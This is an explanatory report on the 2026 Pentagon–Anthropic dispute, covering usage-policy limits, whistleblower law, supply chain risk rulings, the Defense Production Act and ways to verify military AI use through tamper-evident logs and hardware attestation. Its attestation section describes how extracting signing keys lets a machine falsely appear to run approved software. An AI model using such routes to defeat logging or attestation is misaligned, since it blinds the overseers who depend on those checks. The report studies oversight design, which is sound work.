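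*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked at a meeting whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places the meeting in January and quotes a defense official's paraphrase of the answer: "You could call us and we'd work it out."

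Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense "and similar uses". People familiar with the company's view said the company had offered an explicit exception for missile defense.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the supposed approval role as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. It found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions in any other way.

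"Could call" sounds like an offer to help with an unforeseen case, while "would have to call" sounds like a demand for permission, but both could describe the same contract. If the terms prohibit a use and only the company can lift the prohibition, a commander who needs that use has to call. The scope of the prohibitions therefore matters most. If Anthropic's drafts already allowed missile defense, nobody would have needed to call during a missile attack. The two sides traded draft language by email over the following months, and those drafts are better evidence than anyone's memory of the meeting.

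The Pentagon's practical objection is still a good one. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and whoever answered the phone would need a clearance, a secure line and the authority to decide for the company. A call would work in case A because the office could wait a week for an answer. A contract could therefore list the urgent exceptions in advance and require a written request for the rest.

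A developer could also let an employee on site grant exceptions. That would be faster than a telephone call, but it would make the company's approval part of the operation, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

### Legal protection for staff who report wrongdoing

An employee who thinks a project is illegal can report it, and federal law forbids some kinds of retaliation. The rules differ for defense and intelligence contractors.

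The main whistleblower protection for defense contractors' employees is 10 U.S.C. § 4701, *Contractor employees*. It bars employers from firing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against an employee for giving certain recipients information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of wrongdoing. It generally does not protect employees of an intelligence agency's contractors who disclose information about that agency's activities.

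Those employees have separate protection under 50 U.S.C. § 3234, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. The law covers retaliation such as demotion, suspension and termination, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Selected Excerpts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) reports that Congress amended the law in January 2018 to address gaps in contractors' protection. A 1998 law also lets intelligence contractors bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The concern must be a serious problem, such as a violation of law, and not a policy disagreement.

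| | Defense contractors, § 4701 | Intelligence contractors, § 3234 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing covered | Gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, violations of law related to a Pentagon contract, and specific dangers to public health or safety | Violations of federal law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Who may receive the report | Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company officials who handle misconduct | Mainly inspectors general, senior intelligence officials and the congressional intelligence committees |
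| Remedy for retaliation | An inspector general's investigation, possible reinstatement and back pay, and a right to sue if the agency denies relief | Mostly review within the government, with no general right to sue |

Neither law fits a breach of a usage policy very well. The engineer in case A might believe that the office is breaking OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data. But if buying the data is legal, the breach may not be a "violation of law". The engineer could call it an abuse of authority, which § 4701 defines partly as an arbitrary use of power inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract. That argument is plausible but uncertain. Section 4701 also may not cover other transaction agreements, since it refers to contracts and grants.

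The protection has other gaps. Neither law allows an employee to give classified information to a journalist or an uncleared manager. Section 4701 prohibits an employer from retaliating even when a Pentagon official requests it, unless the official has the authority to order the action and leaves the company no choice. The office can also keep profiling people while an inspector general investigates.

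An employee can also resign in protest. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, did so publicly on March 7, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had "deserved more deliberation than they got". She could explain her reasons because OpenAI had announced the agreement she objected to, but an engineer who resigned over a classified project could not.

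### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who raise concerns also depend on their employer's support. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that they had been fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

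In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. They worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Neither side connects the dismissals with military work, and it is unclear from the public accounts who is right. But the case matters for embedded staff because the two sides disagree about whether the rules on sharing sensitive information were clear. A researcher on a classified network handles such information every day, under stricter rules and with criminal penalties for some mistakes. If OpenAI wants its researchers to report misuse, it needs to tell them in writing whom they may inform. § 4701 does not list outside evaluators like METR as recipients, so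 it would probably not protect a researcher who told one about case A, even if the evaluator's staff held the right clearances.

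## Can the government override or punish a developer's limits?

The government can refuse to buy from a developer that sets limits, and can make open-ended terms a condition of every sale. An appeals court has also let the Pentagon keep one such developer's models out of its contractors' military work, partly because of limits the developer had trained into them. The government has not yet forced a company to supply a model without its limits, though Hegseth threatened to.

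### Choosing another supplier

Like any other customer, the government can buy from another supplier. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), and neither side in the Anthropic dispute contests it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August but left the Pentagon free to use whichever AI supplier it prefers.

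This threat is weaker if the customer can't easily replace the product, so the removal of Claude helps show how much bargaining power Anthropic had. At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. After President Trump's order three days later, civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon needed longer, and on March 5 its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks.

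Claude was harder to replace for the Pentagon, which had built it into Palantir's software, than for a civilian office that used it to draft letters. But if Palantir's technology chief was right in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, the advantage this gave Anthropic lasted months rather than years.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost its contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon canceled them after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her temporary order in March.

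A new model can also restore some of a developer's bargaining power. On April 7, Anthropic announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying it around the same time. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude.

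### Open-ended terms for every supplier

A developer can hold out for its own terms only if the customer is willing to negotiate. Hegseth's January memo was meant to end such negotiations at the Pentagon by requiring "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for the contracts it manages but later dropped the most important parts.

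The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to give the government an irrevocable license to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused to produce an output or carry out an analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the system's developer. The draft stated that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights.

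That exception affects the choice of safeguard. If a civilian agency had carried out the profiling in case A under the March draft, the developer could not have used a classifier to block the profiles just because they broke its usage policy. The developer could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the model, since removing it would usually mean retraining. The agency and the contractor could also have agreed to change the license for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power might have kept its limits.

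GSA removed both the license and the ban on refusals in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA issued the final clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. The main account of the final clause, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), does not mention either provision being restored.

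| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | License removed in June, with no report of its return |
| Refusals | None based on a company's "discretionary policies" | Ban removed in June, with no report of its return |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the company fixes performance problems | "At any time" |
| Changes that weaken safety guardrails | Company must report them within seven days | Company must report them within seven days |
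| Political content | The system must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |

The final clause overrides any conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Usage policies probably still have a place in civilian contracts, however. The clause doesn't include a license for every lawful purpose, so a ban on mass surveillance may not conflict with it. An agency that wanted to remove the ban would have to negotiate that separately.

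The clause could still make a usage policy harder to monitor. The March draft had an "eyes off" rule that restricted human review of government data, including prompts. The final version lets companies that provide hosting, support or security see government data only as needed to perform the contract. A developer would have difficulty arguing that the contract required its staff to read prompts for signs of case A.

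Officials can also put some pressure on developers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an agency could use the clause's language on accuracy and objectivity "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though Anex-Ries considers the final version much better than the drafts. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. A model that declined to profile Americans because of their right to privacy, for example, might be labeled ideological.

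GSA's retreat does not affect the agreements the Pentagon signs itself, which remain subject to Hegseth's memo. A developer may therefore be able to keep a limit when it sells a model to the Treasury, even though it would have to give up that limit to sell the same model to the Army.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

A supply chain risk designation goes further than refusing to buy, because it also affects what other companies may use. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws on the same day, March 3. Congress passed the older one in 2010, and it is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts, but they define the risk differently:

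| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared action | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Feared effect | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
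| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by 2 to 1 |

Under both laws, the Pentagon must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

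Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under § 4713. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic under § 4713 while the § 3252 case continued.

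Anthropic stood to lose far more from the designation than from the end of its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

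Much of that fear came from Hegseth's announcement on February 27, which barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer airline passengers' questions. The government's lawyers later took a much narrower position, saying that § 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. But a cautious company might have dropped Claude before the lawyers explained this.

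### Why Judge Lin set the designation aside

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. Michael had argued in a memo that it did, because its "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it a veto over operations. In Lin's view, Congress was concerned with covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. When the Pentagon first implemented the law in 2012, its instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A company that asks difficult questions and insists on a contract term does not fit that description.

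The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that nothing in the evidence suggested Anthropic would.

The Pentagon had also made procedural mistakes. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. Michael said a reorganization had moved the responsibility to his office. The assessment was four pages long and dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth ordered the result. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were not available, but the letters did not include the discussion of such measures that the law requires.

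Lin's broadest finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Lin also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion took effect. The government's lawyers did not defend the ban on all commercial activity, and conceded that no law authorized it.

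### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under § 4713. The majority relied on the limits trained into Claude, which had blocked some government requests, and on a dispute over an overseas operation.

The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had failed to give Anthropic a fair hearing. The company promptly learned of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and could then contest them. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and told the court on June 4 that it had received the decision. It later challenged the exclusion in a second petition, which the court combined with the first.

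On free speech, Katsas relied mainly on the order of events, in a passage that law professor Eugene Volokh quotes at Reason. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's harsh language but described the core of the dispute as contractual.

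The court had taken a similar view in April, when it refused to pause the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's account of the D.C. Circuit case. Lin gave the financial harm more weight and found no evidence that the measures would prevent a specific danger.

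### How much did the definitions matter?

Much of the disagreement over the statutes comes from their wording. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", and Anthropic could argue that an American company in a contract dispute is not one. That argument is unavailable under § 4713, the newer law, which refers to a "person", a term that obviously includes Anthropic. Section 4713 also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, a word that can describe open as well as secret behavior. The word in § 3252, "subvert", is harder to apply to a limit that a company announces and defends in public.

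It is less clear whether § 4713 requires bad faith. The general words "otherwise manipulate" come after sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only similar things. On that reading, the law would apply to a supplier that secretly makes a model give bad advice, but not to one that trains it to decline a task and tells the customer. But Congress used broader language in 2018 than in 2010, and courts usually assume such changes have a purpose.

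The broad reading could cover a lot of ordinary software. For example, the tracking program that was supposed to limit the Navy's 3D viewer to 20 users at once would have denied access to a 21st user. Congress probably did not think of a license limit as a supply chain risk. But AI refusals are less predictable than a user cap, and the Pentagon had a better reason to worry if it could not tell in advance what a model would refuse.

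The definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both cases. Each court found support for its view in the sequence of events, but in his February 26 statement Amodei both gave his final refusal of the contract term and publicly criticized the Pentagon, so the designation a day later could have been a response to either.

Other evidence is mixed. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth told Anthropic that it would be designated unless it accepted "all lawful uses". That supports the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth was making the punishment depend on the contract. But the ban on all commercial activity did nothing to make the Pentagon's systems safer, and is hard to explain except as an attempt to hurt the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, while Lin was also reviewing the wider measures.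 The contract may therefore explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and anger at the company's public statements may explain why the government went much further.

Both rulings can remain in force. Civilian agencies cannot enforce Trump's order against Anthropic, and contractors can do business with the company outside their Pentagon work. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain under § 4713.

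### The dissent and the request for rehearing

According to Reason, Judge Karen Henderson concluded that § 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not rule on the free speech claim. At the May hearing, she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). She also called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). These remarks suggest she thought the law required some intent to do harm.

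On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which would require a majority of the court's active judges to agree. The request was still pending in late November. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit later agrees with Lin about free speech, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about the same events, making the Supreme Court more likely to take the case.

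### When a safeguard becomes a reason for exclusion

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is unfavorable to developers that rely on technical safeguards, because the majority treated the limits trained into Claude as part of the risk. Under that reasoning, a developer could face trouble over the design of its model as well as its contract terms.

Suppose that in case A, one developer bans profiling in its contract and another trains its model to refuse to write the profiles. The analysts can break the contract without noticing, while the trained refusal might stop some of their work. But the refusal also fits § 4713 more closely, because the developer has changed the product's design in a way that denies the user a function. A more reliable safeguard is therefore easier for the Pentagon to describe as a supply chain risk.

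OpenAI's safety stack seems more exposed to this argument than Claude Gov was, because OpenAI could update a classifier to block a type of request it had allowed the day before. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement and has shown no sign of wanting to designate OpenAI. But OpenAI's protection comes from its good relationship with the department, and that relationship could change.

The majority relied on several facts together, including the contract dispute, and did not have to decide whether trained limits alone would justify excluding a model. The ruling therefore does not mean that the Pentagon can exclude every model that refuses requests. The Pentagon also has to consider less intrusive measures. If a model refused useful work, the most obvious measure would be asking the developer to fix it, as the CDC did.

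Telling the Pentagon about a limit in advance helps a developer under Lin's reading of § 3252, because an open restriction is not sabotage. It helps less under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, since Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions and still lost. A developer may also be unable to list every refusal in advance. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to follow general principles, such as respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might decline to profile a church congregation even though nobody at the company had written a rule about churches.

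The government told Lin that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral views. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have protected the company. If the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic that much, no combination of contract terms and technical safeguards would have been enough to satisfy it.

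Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would weaken developers' written limits, which depend heavily on outside pressure.

### The Defense Production Act

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions, instead of excluding the company.

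The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime. The government has mostly used these powers to get physical goods, such as steel or medical supplies, faster. Using them to change what a product will do would be much more unusual.

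Anthropic would have had reasonable arguments against such an order. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was a regular term, and that it had never sold a version of Claude for mass surveillance. The Pentagon could have replied that the terms were not fixed, since Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a more permissive policy than ordinary customers get. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to rule on these arguments.

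The threat also weakened the government's case for the designation. As Lin pointed out, an order under the act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The Pentagon had no apparent reason to force a company it suspected of sabotage to keep supplying its classified networks.

A government order canceling a written prohibition could take effect immediately, because the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude. Removing a trained refusal would take longer, because someone would have to retrain the model and test it again. Anthropic's engineers know best how to do this, but they objected to the work. The Pentagon would have to rely on them even though it had already said it feared the company would tamper with its models.

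Trump made a related threat on February 27. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out, he would make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow". Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the threat may have had no effect. But a developer that wanted to withdraw immediately, for example after discovering case A, would have to consider whether the government would let it.

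## Could compliance be checked without exposing military secrets?

Compliance could be checked to a fair extent without exposing military secrets. The military could record how it uses a model and let an inspector with a security clearance read the records, while the developer learned only whether the office had kept to the terms. This could detect case A if the inspector chose the right office. Case B would also require records from the weapon's own software. The published contract terms do not provide for such checks, though the blacked-out "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement might.

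Compliance is hard to check without exposing military secrets because an enemy would want the same evidence as the developer. To show that nobody is profiling Americans, the Pentagon would have to reveal whom its analysts ask about. To show that an officer approves each strike, it would have to reveal which targets it has found and how quickly it can hit them.

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The United Kingdom and Norway built a prototype device that measures an object's radiation and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. A check on AI could also return a short answer. But a detector can measure radiation, while inspectors would usually have to work out the purpose of an analyst's request from other documents.

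### Logs that reveal tampering

The simplest approach is for the government to log every request and answer in a way that exposes later changes. This relies on a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The log then works as follows:

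1. The system saves the first request with its answer, the time and the user's office, and computes a hash of that entry.
2. It copies this hash into the second entry before computing the second entry's hash.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. Every evening, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the office.

If an official deletes a request from last March, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The official could recompute all the later hashes in a few minutes, but the last one would then differ from the copy held outside, which is why keeping that copy is essential. A hash does not reveal the requests, so even the developer could keep the copies.

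Storage costs little, since a million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each add up to about 3.7 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Drone footage would take far more space.

The Pentagon's inspector general would be an obvious choice to check compliance, because the office has cleared investigators and a legal right to the department's records. In case A, an investigator could see the whole project, from cleaning the files to writing the profiles. Unlike a classifier, the investigator could also request the data seller's invoice and the lawyers' memo on the purchase. The analysts think their work is legal, so they would have little reason to hide it. The developer might then learn only that one office had broken the surveillance term and stopped.

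Finding the office that is violating the contract is harder. If 3,000 offices use the model and investigators can examine 60 a year, choosing at random gives them a 2% chance of reaching the right one in any year. But if purchasing records show that only 40 offices buy location data, investigators could examine all of them within a year.

In case B, the model's log would not show whether an officer approved the target, so the investigator also needs the records of the software that released the weapon. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require the military, where practicable, to keep records of target selection data, the system's "decision logic" and the operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the attack.

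Such records would also help investigators review strikes that a person formally approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time may approve strikes without evaluating them, Axios reports. If the log showed an officer approving 300 targets at two seconds each, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that anyone had checked them. But an exploding drone destroys its log, so it has to transmit the entries first, and an enemy may be jamming its radio.

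Chaining does not prove that the log is complete, because an office could send its requests to a second copy of the model that keeps no log. Chaining also does not prove that an entry is true. If an analyst mistakenly noted that a file covers only foreigners, the note would stay in the log unchanged. The developer has to trust the people who run the logging system as well as the inspector.

### What a chip can prove

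Hardware attestation could help with the problem of a copy of the model being run without logging. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that the machine loads, such as the model, the filter and the logging program, and signs the hashes with the key. Someone elsewhere can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the approved versions, while the requests stay on the machine.

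If a contractor retrained the model to stop refusing requests, or switched off the log, the hashes would change. A developer could therefore confirm, without seeing what anyone typed, that a machine in a classified data center was running the agreed software. The developer would still need a list of the machines, because a chip can only verify the computer it is installed in.

Some of this technology is already in wide use. NVIDIA built attestation into its H100 generation of AI chips. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, an iPhone sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection.

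In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues also adapted the method to audits by running safety tests on a model inside a sealed part of a computer. A user can verify that the results belong to the model they are using, without seeing the developer's weights or the auditor's test questions, which also stay secret from each other. The Pentagon could use something similar to show that a model on its network still passes an agreed test.

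Another method replaces the chip with a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) does this without revealing the model's weights, but a proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. That is far too slow to check every request, though an inspector might check a few this way.

Attestation is weaker against someone with physical access to the servers, as the Pentagon or its contractor has. In October 2025, the paper "TEE.fail" showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel and AMD machines. With those keys, an attacker can make a machine appear to run software that it isn't running. The attack could also undermine NVIDIA's protections. An ordinary intelligence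 office is unlikely to attempt this, but the developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the servers.

Even perfect attestation proves only which software is running. In case A, the analysts could profile two million people with the approved model, filter and log all in place, and every check would pass.

It could do more in case B if it covered the program that controls the drones as well as the model. An inspector could read that program and confirm that it cannot release a weapon until an officer approves the target. If a programmer later removed that step, the hash would change. An officer could still approve everything without looking, or a unit could use a different control program, but no one could turn an approved system into case B undetected through a software update. The developer would also need the integrator's cooperation, because the integrator usually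 writes this program.

### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon could instead report to Congress. This would avoid the objection that a private company is supervising the military. A report might include the number of offices that use a model to analyze data on Americans, the legal basis for each project, and the breaches that inspectors found. The details could go in a classified annex.

Some duties of this kind already exist. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report periodically, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The following year's act included a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the legal research group LawAI. Another provision of the annual defense act directs intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of their AI along with its performance, according to Tech Policy Press. But the agencies would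 be assessing themselves, and many Pentagon offices that might run a project like case A are not intelligence agencies.

The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would do less to solve this problem than its supporters suggest. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it to strengthen the Pentagon's oversight of its largest AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, report any theft of weights within 72 hours and report worrying model behavior within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

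The reporting duties that Vincent describes require OpenAI to report to the Pentagon. They would help the Pentagon monitor the company, but would not help OpenAI or Congress check on the Pentagon's own conduct.

Gillibrand's earlier bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is much closer to what a developer would need. It would require logs adequate for oversight and investigation, approval by a senior official, and notice to the two Armed Services Committees 15 days before the Pentagon first deploys a high-consequence category of AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours afterwards.

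The bill also describes case A almost exactly. It would generally prohibit using AI to match a US person's identity across datasets or to conduct "pattern-of-life analysis" (mapping someone's habits, movements and associations). The exception for counterintelligence covers only dealing with a "specific, credible, and articulable threat", so a general search for spies in millions of records probably would not qualify. Case B would also be illegal unless Congress passed a resolution naming the weapon system, and that approval would expire after three years.

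| Proposal | Who reports to whom | What it would show in case A | What it would show in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, June | Pentagon to Congress, before first deployment | Any permitted category of domestic analysis, but not each office's project | The system, since Congress would have to approve it |
| Kelly, June | Pentagon to Congress, twice a year | Nothing | A summary of autonomous weapons, and briefings on failures |
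| Senate committee's defense bill, June | Failures go into a central repository | Probably nothing | Failures and near misses |
| Banks and Gillibrand, October | Companies to the Pentagon | The company's security, not the customer's use | The company's security, not the customer's use |

The proposed repositories, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would record mistakes. Kelly's bill would even cover a system that selected the wrong target but did not fire. But if the drones in case B attacked exactly the vehicles their commander described, they would not have malfunctioned, so the repositories might never include the attack.

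Restrictions on military AI are most likely to become law through the annual defense bill. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This wording could protect a foreign student in Ohio, whom a ban limited to "U.S. persons" might leave out. But the Arms Control Association considers the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. The House plan called for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

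According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's version. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber supported, and the committee's AI rules have no force unless the enacted law includes them.

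### How the United States checks exported weapons

The US government already checks how foreign buyers use the weapons it sells them. Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, which Congress added in 1996, requires a monitoring program for exported weapons. The program must, as far as practicable, give "reasonable assurance" that buyers follow US rules on use, security and resale, and that they use the weapons for the purposes the United States supplied them for.

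The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program checks arms sold between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern program checks arms sold by companies. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night vision devices, US officials visit the buyer's storage sites and compare serial numbers with their own list. Blue Lantern checks a few hundred exports a year, a small share of those it covers, and selects them by risk.

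The checks often fall behind. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. Inspectors were too few and could not travel freely in a country at war. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had stolen or resold the equipment.

A more basic gap is that confirming what a buyer has does not reveal how the buyer uses it. A serial number can show that a buyer still has a missile launcher, but not whom the buyer has fired at. A 2022 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined US support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen. It found that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible unauthorized use of US equipment there. Another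 2022 GAO report described how Guatemala's government had driven jeeps supplied by the Pentagon near the US embassy in 2018, apparently to intimidate its staff. Counting the jeeps would not have revealed this misuse. Similarly, attestation can confirm which AI model is installed but not what it is used for.

The comparison still weakens the argument that any outside check makes a military unable to fight, because the Pentagon expects foreign armies to admit outsiders to their weapons stores. The Pentagon could reply that those inspectors work for an elected government, and that a company lacks that standing. That is a fair objection to inspections by OpenAI's staff, but not to inspections by the Pentagon's own inspector general or the GAO.

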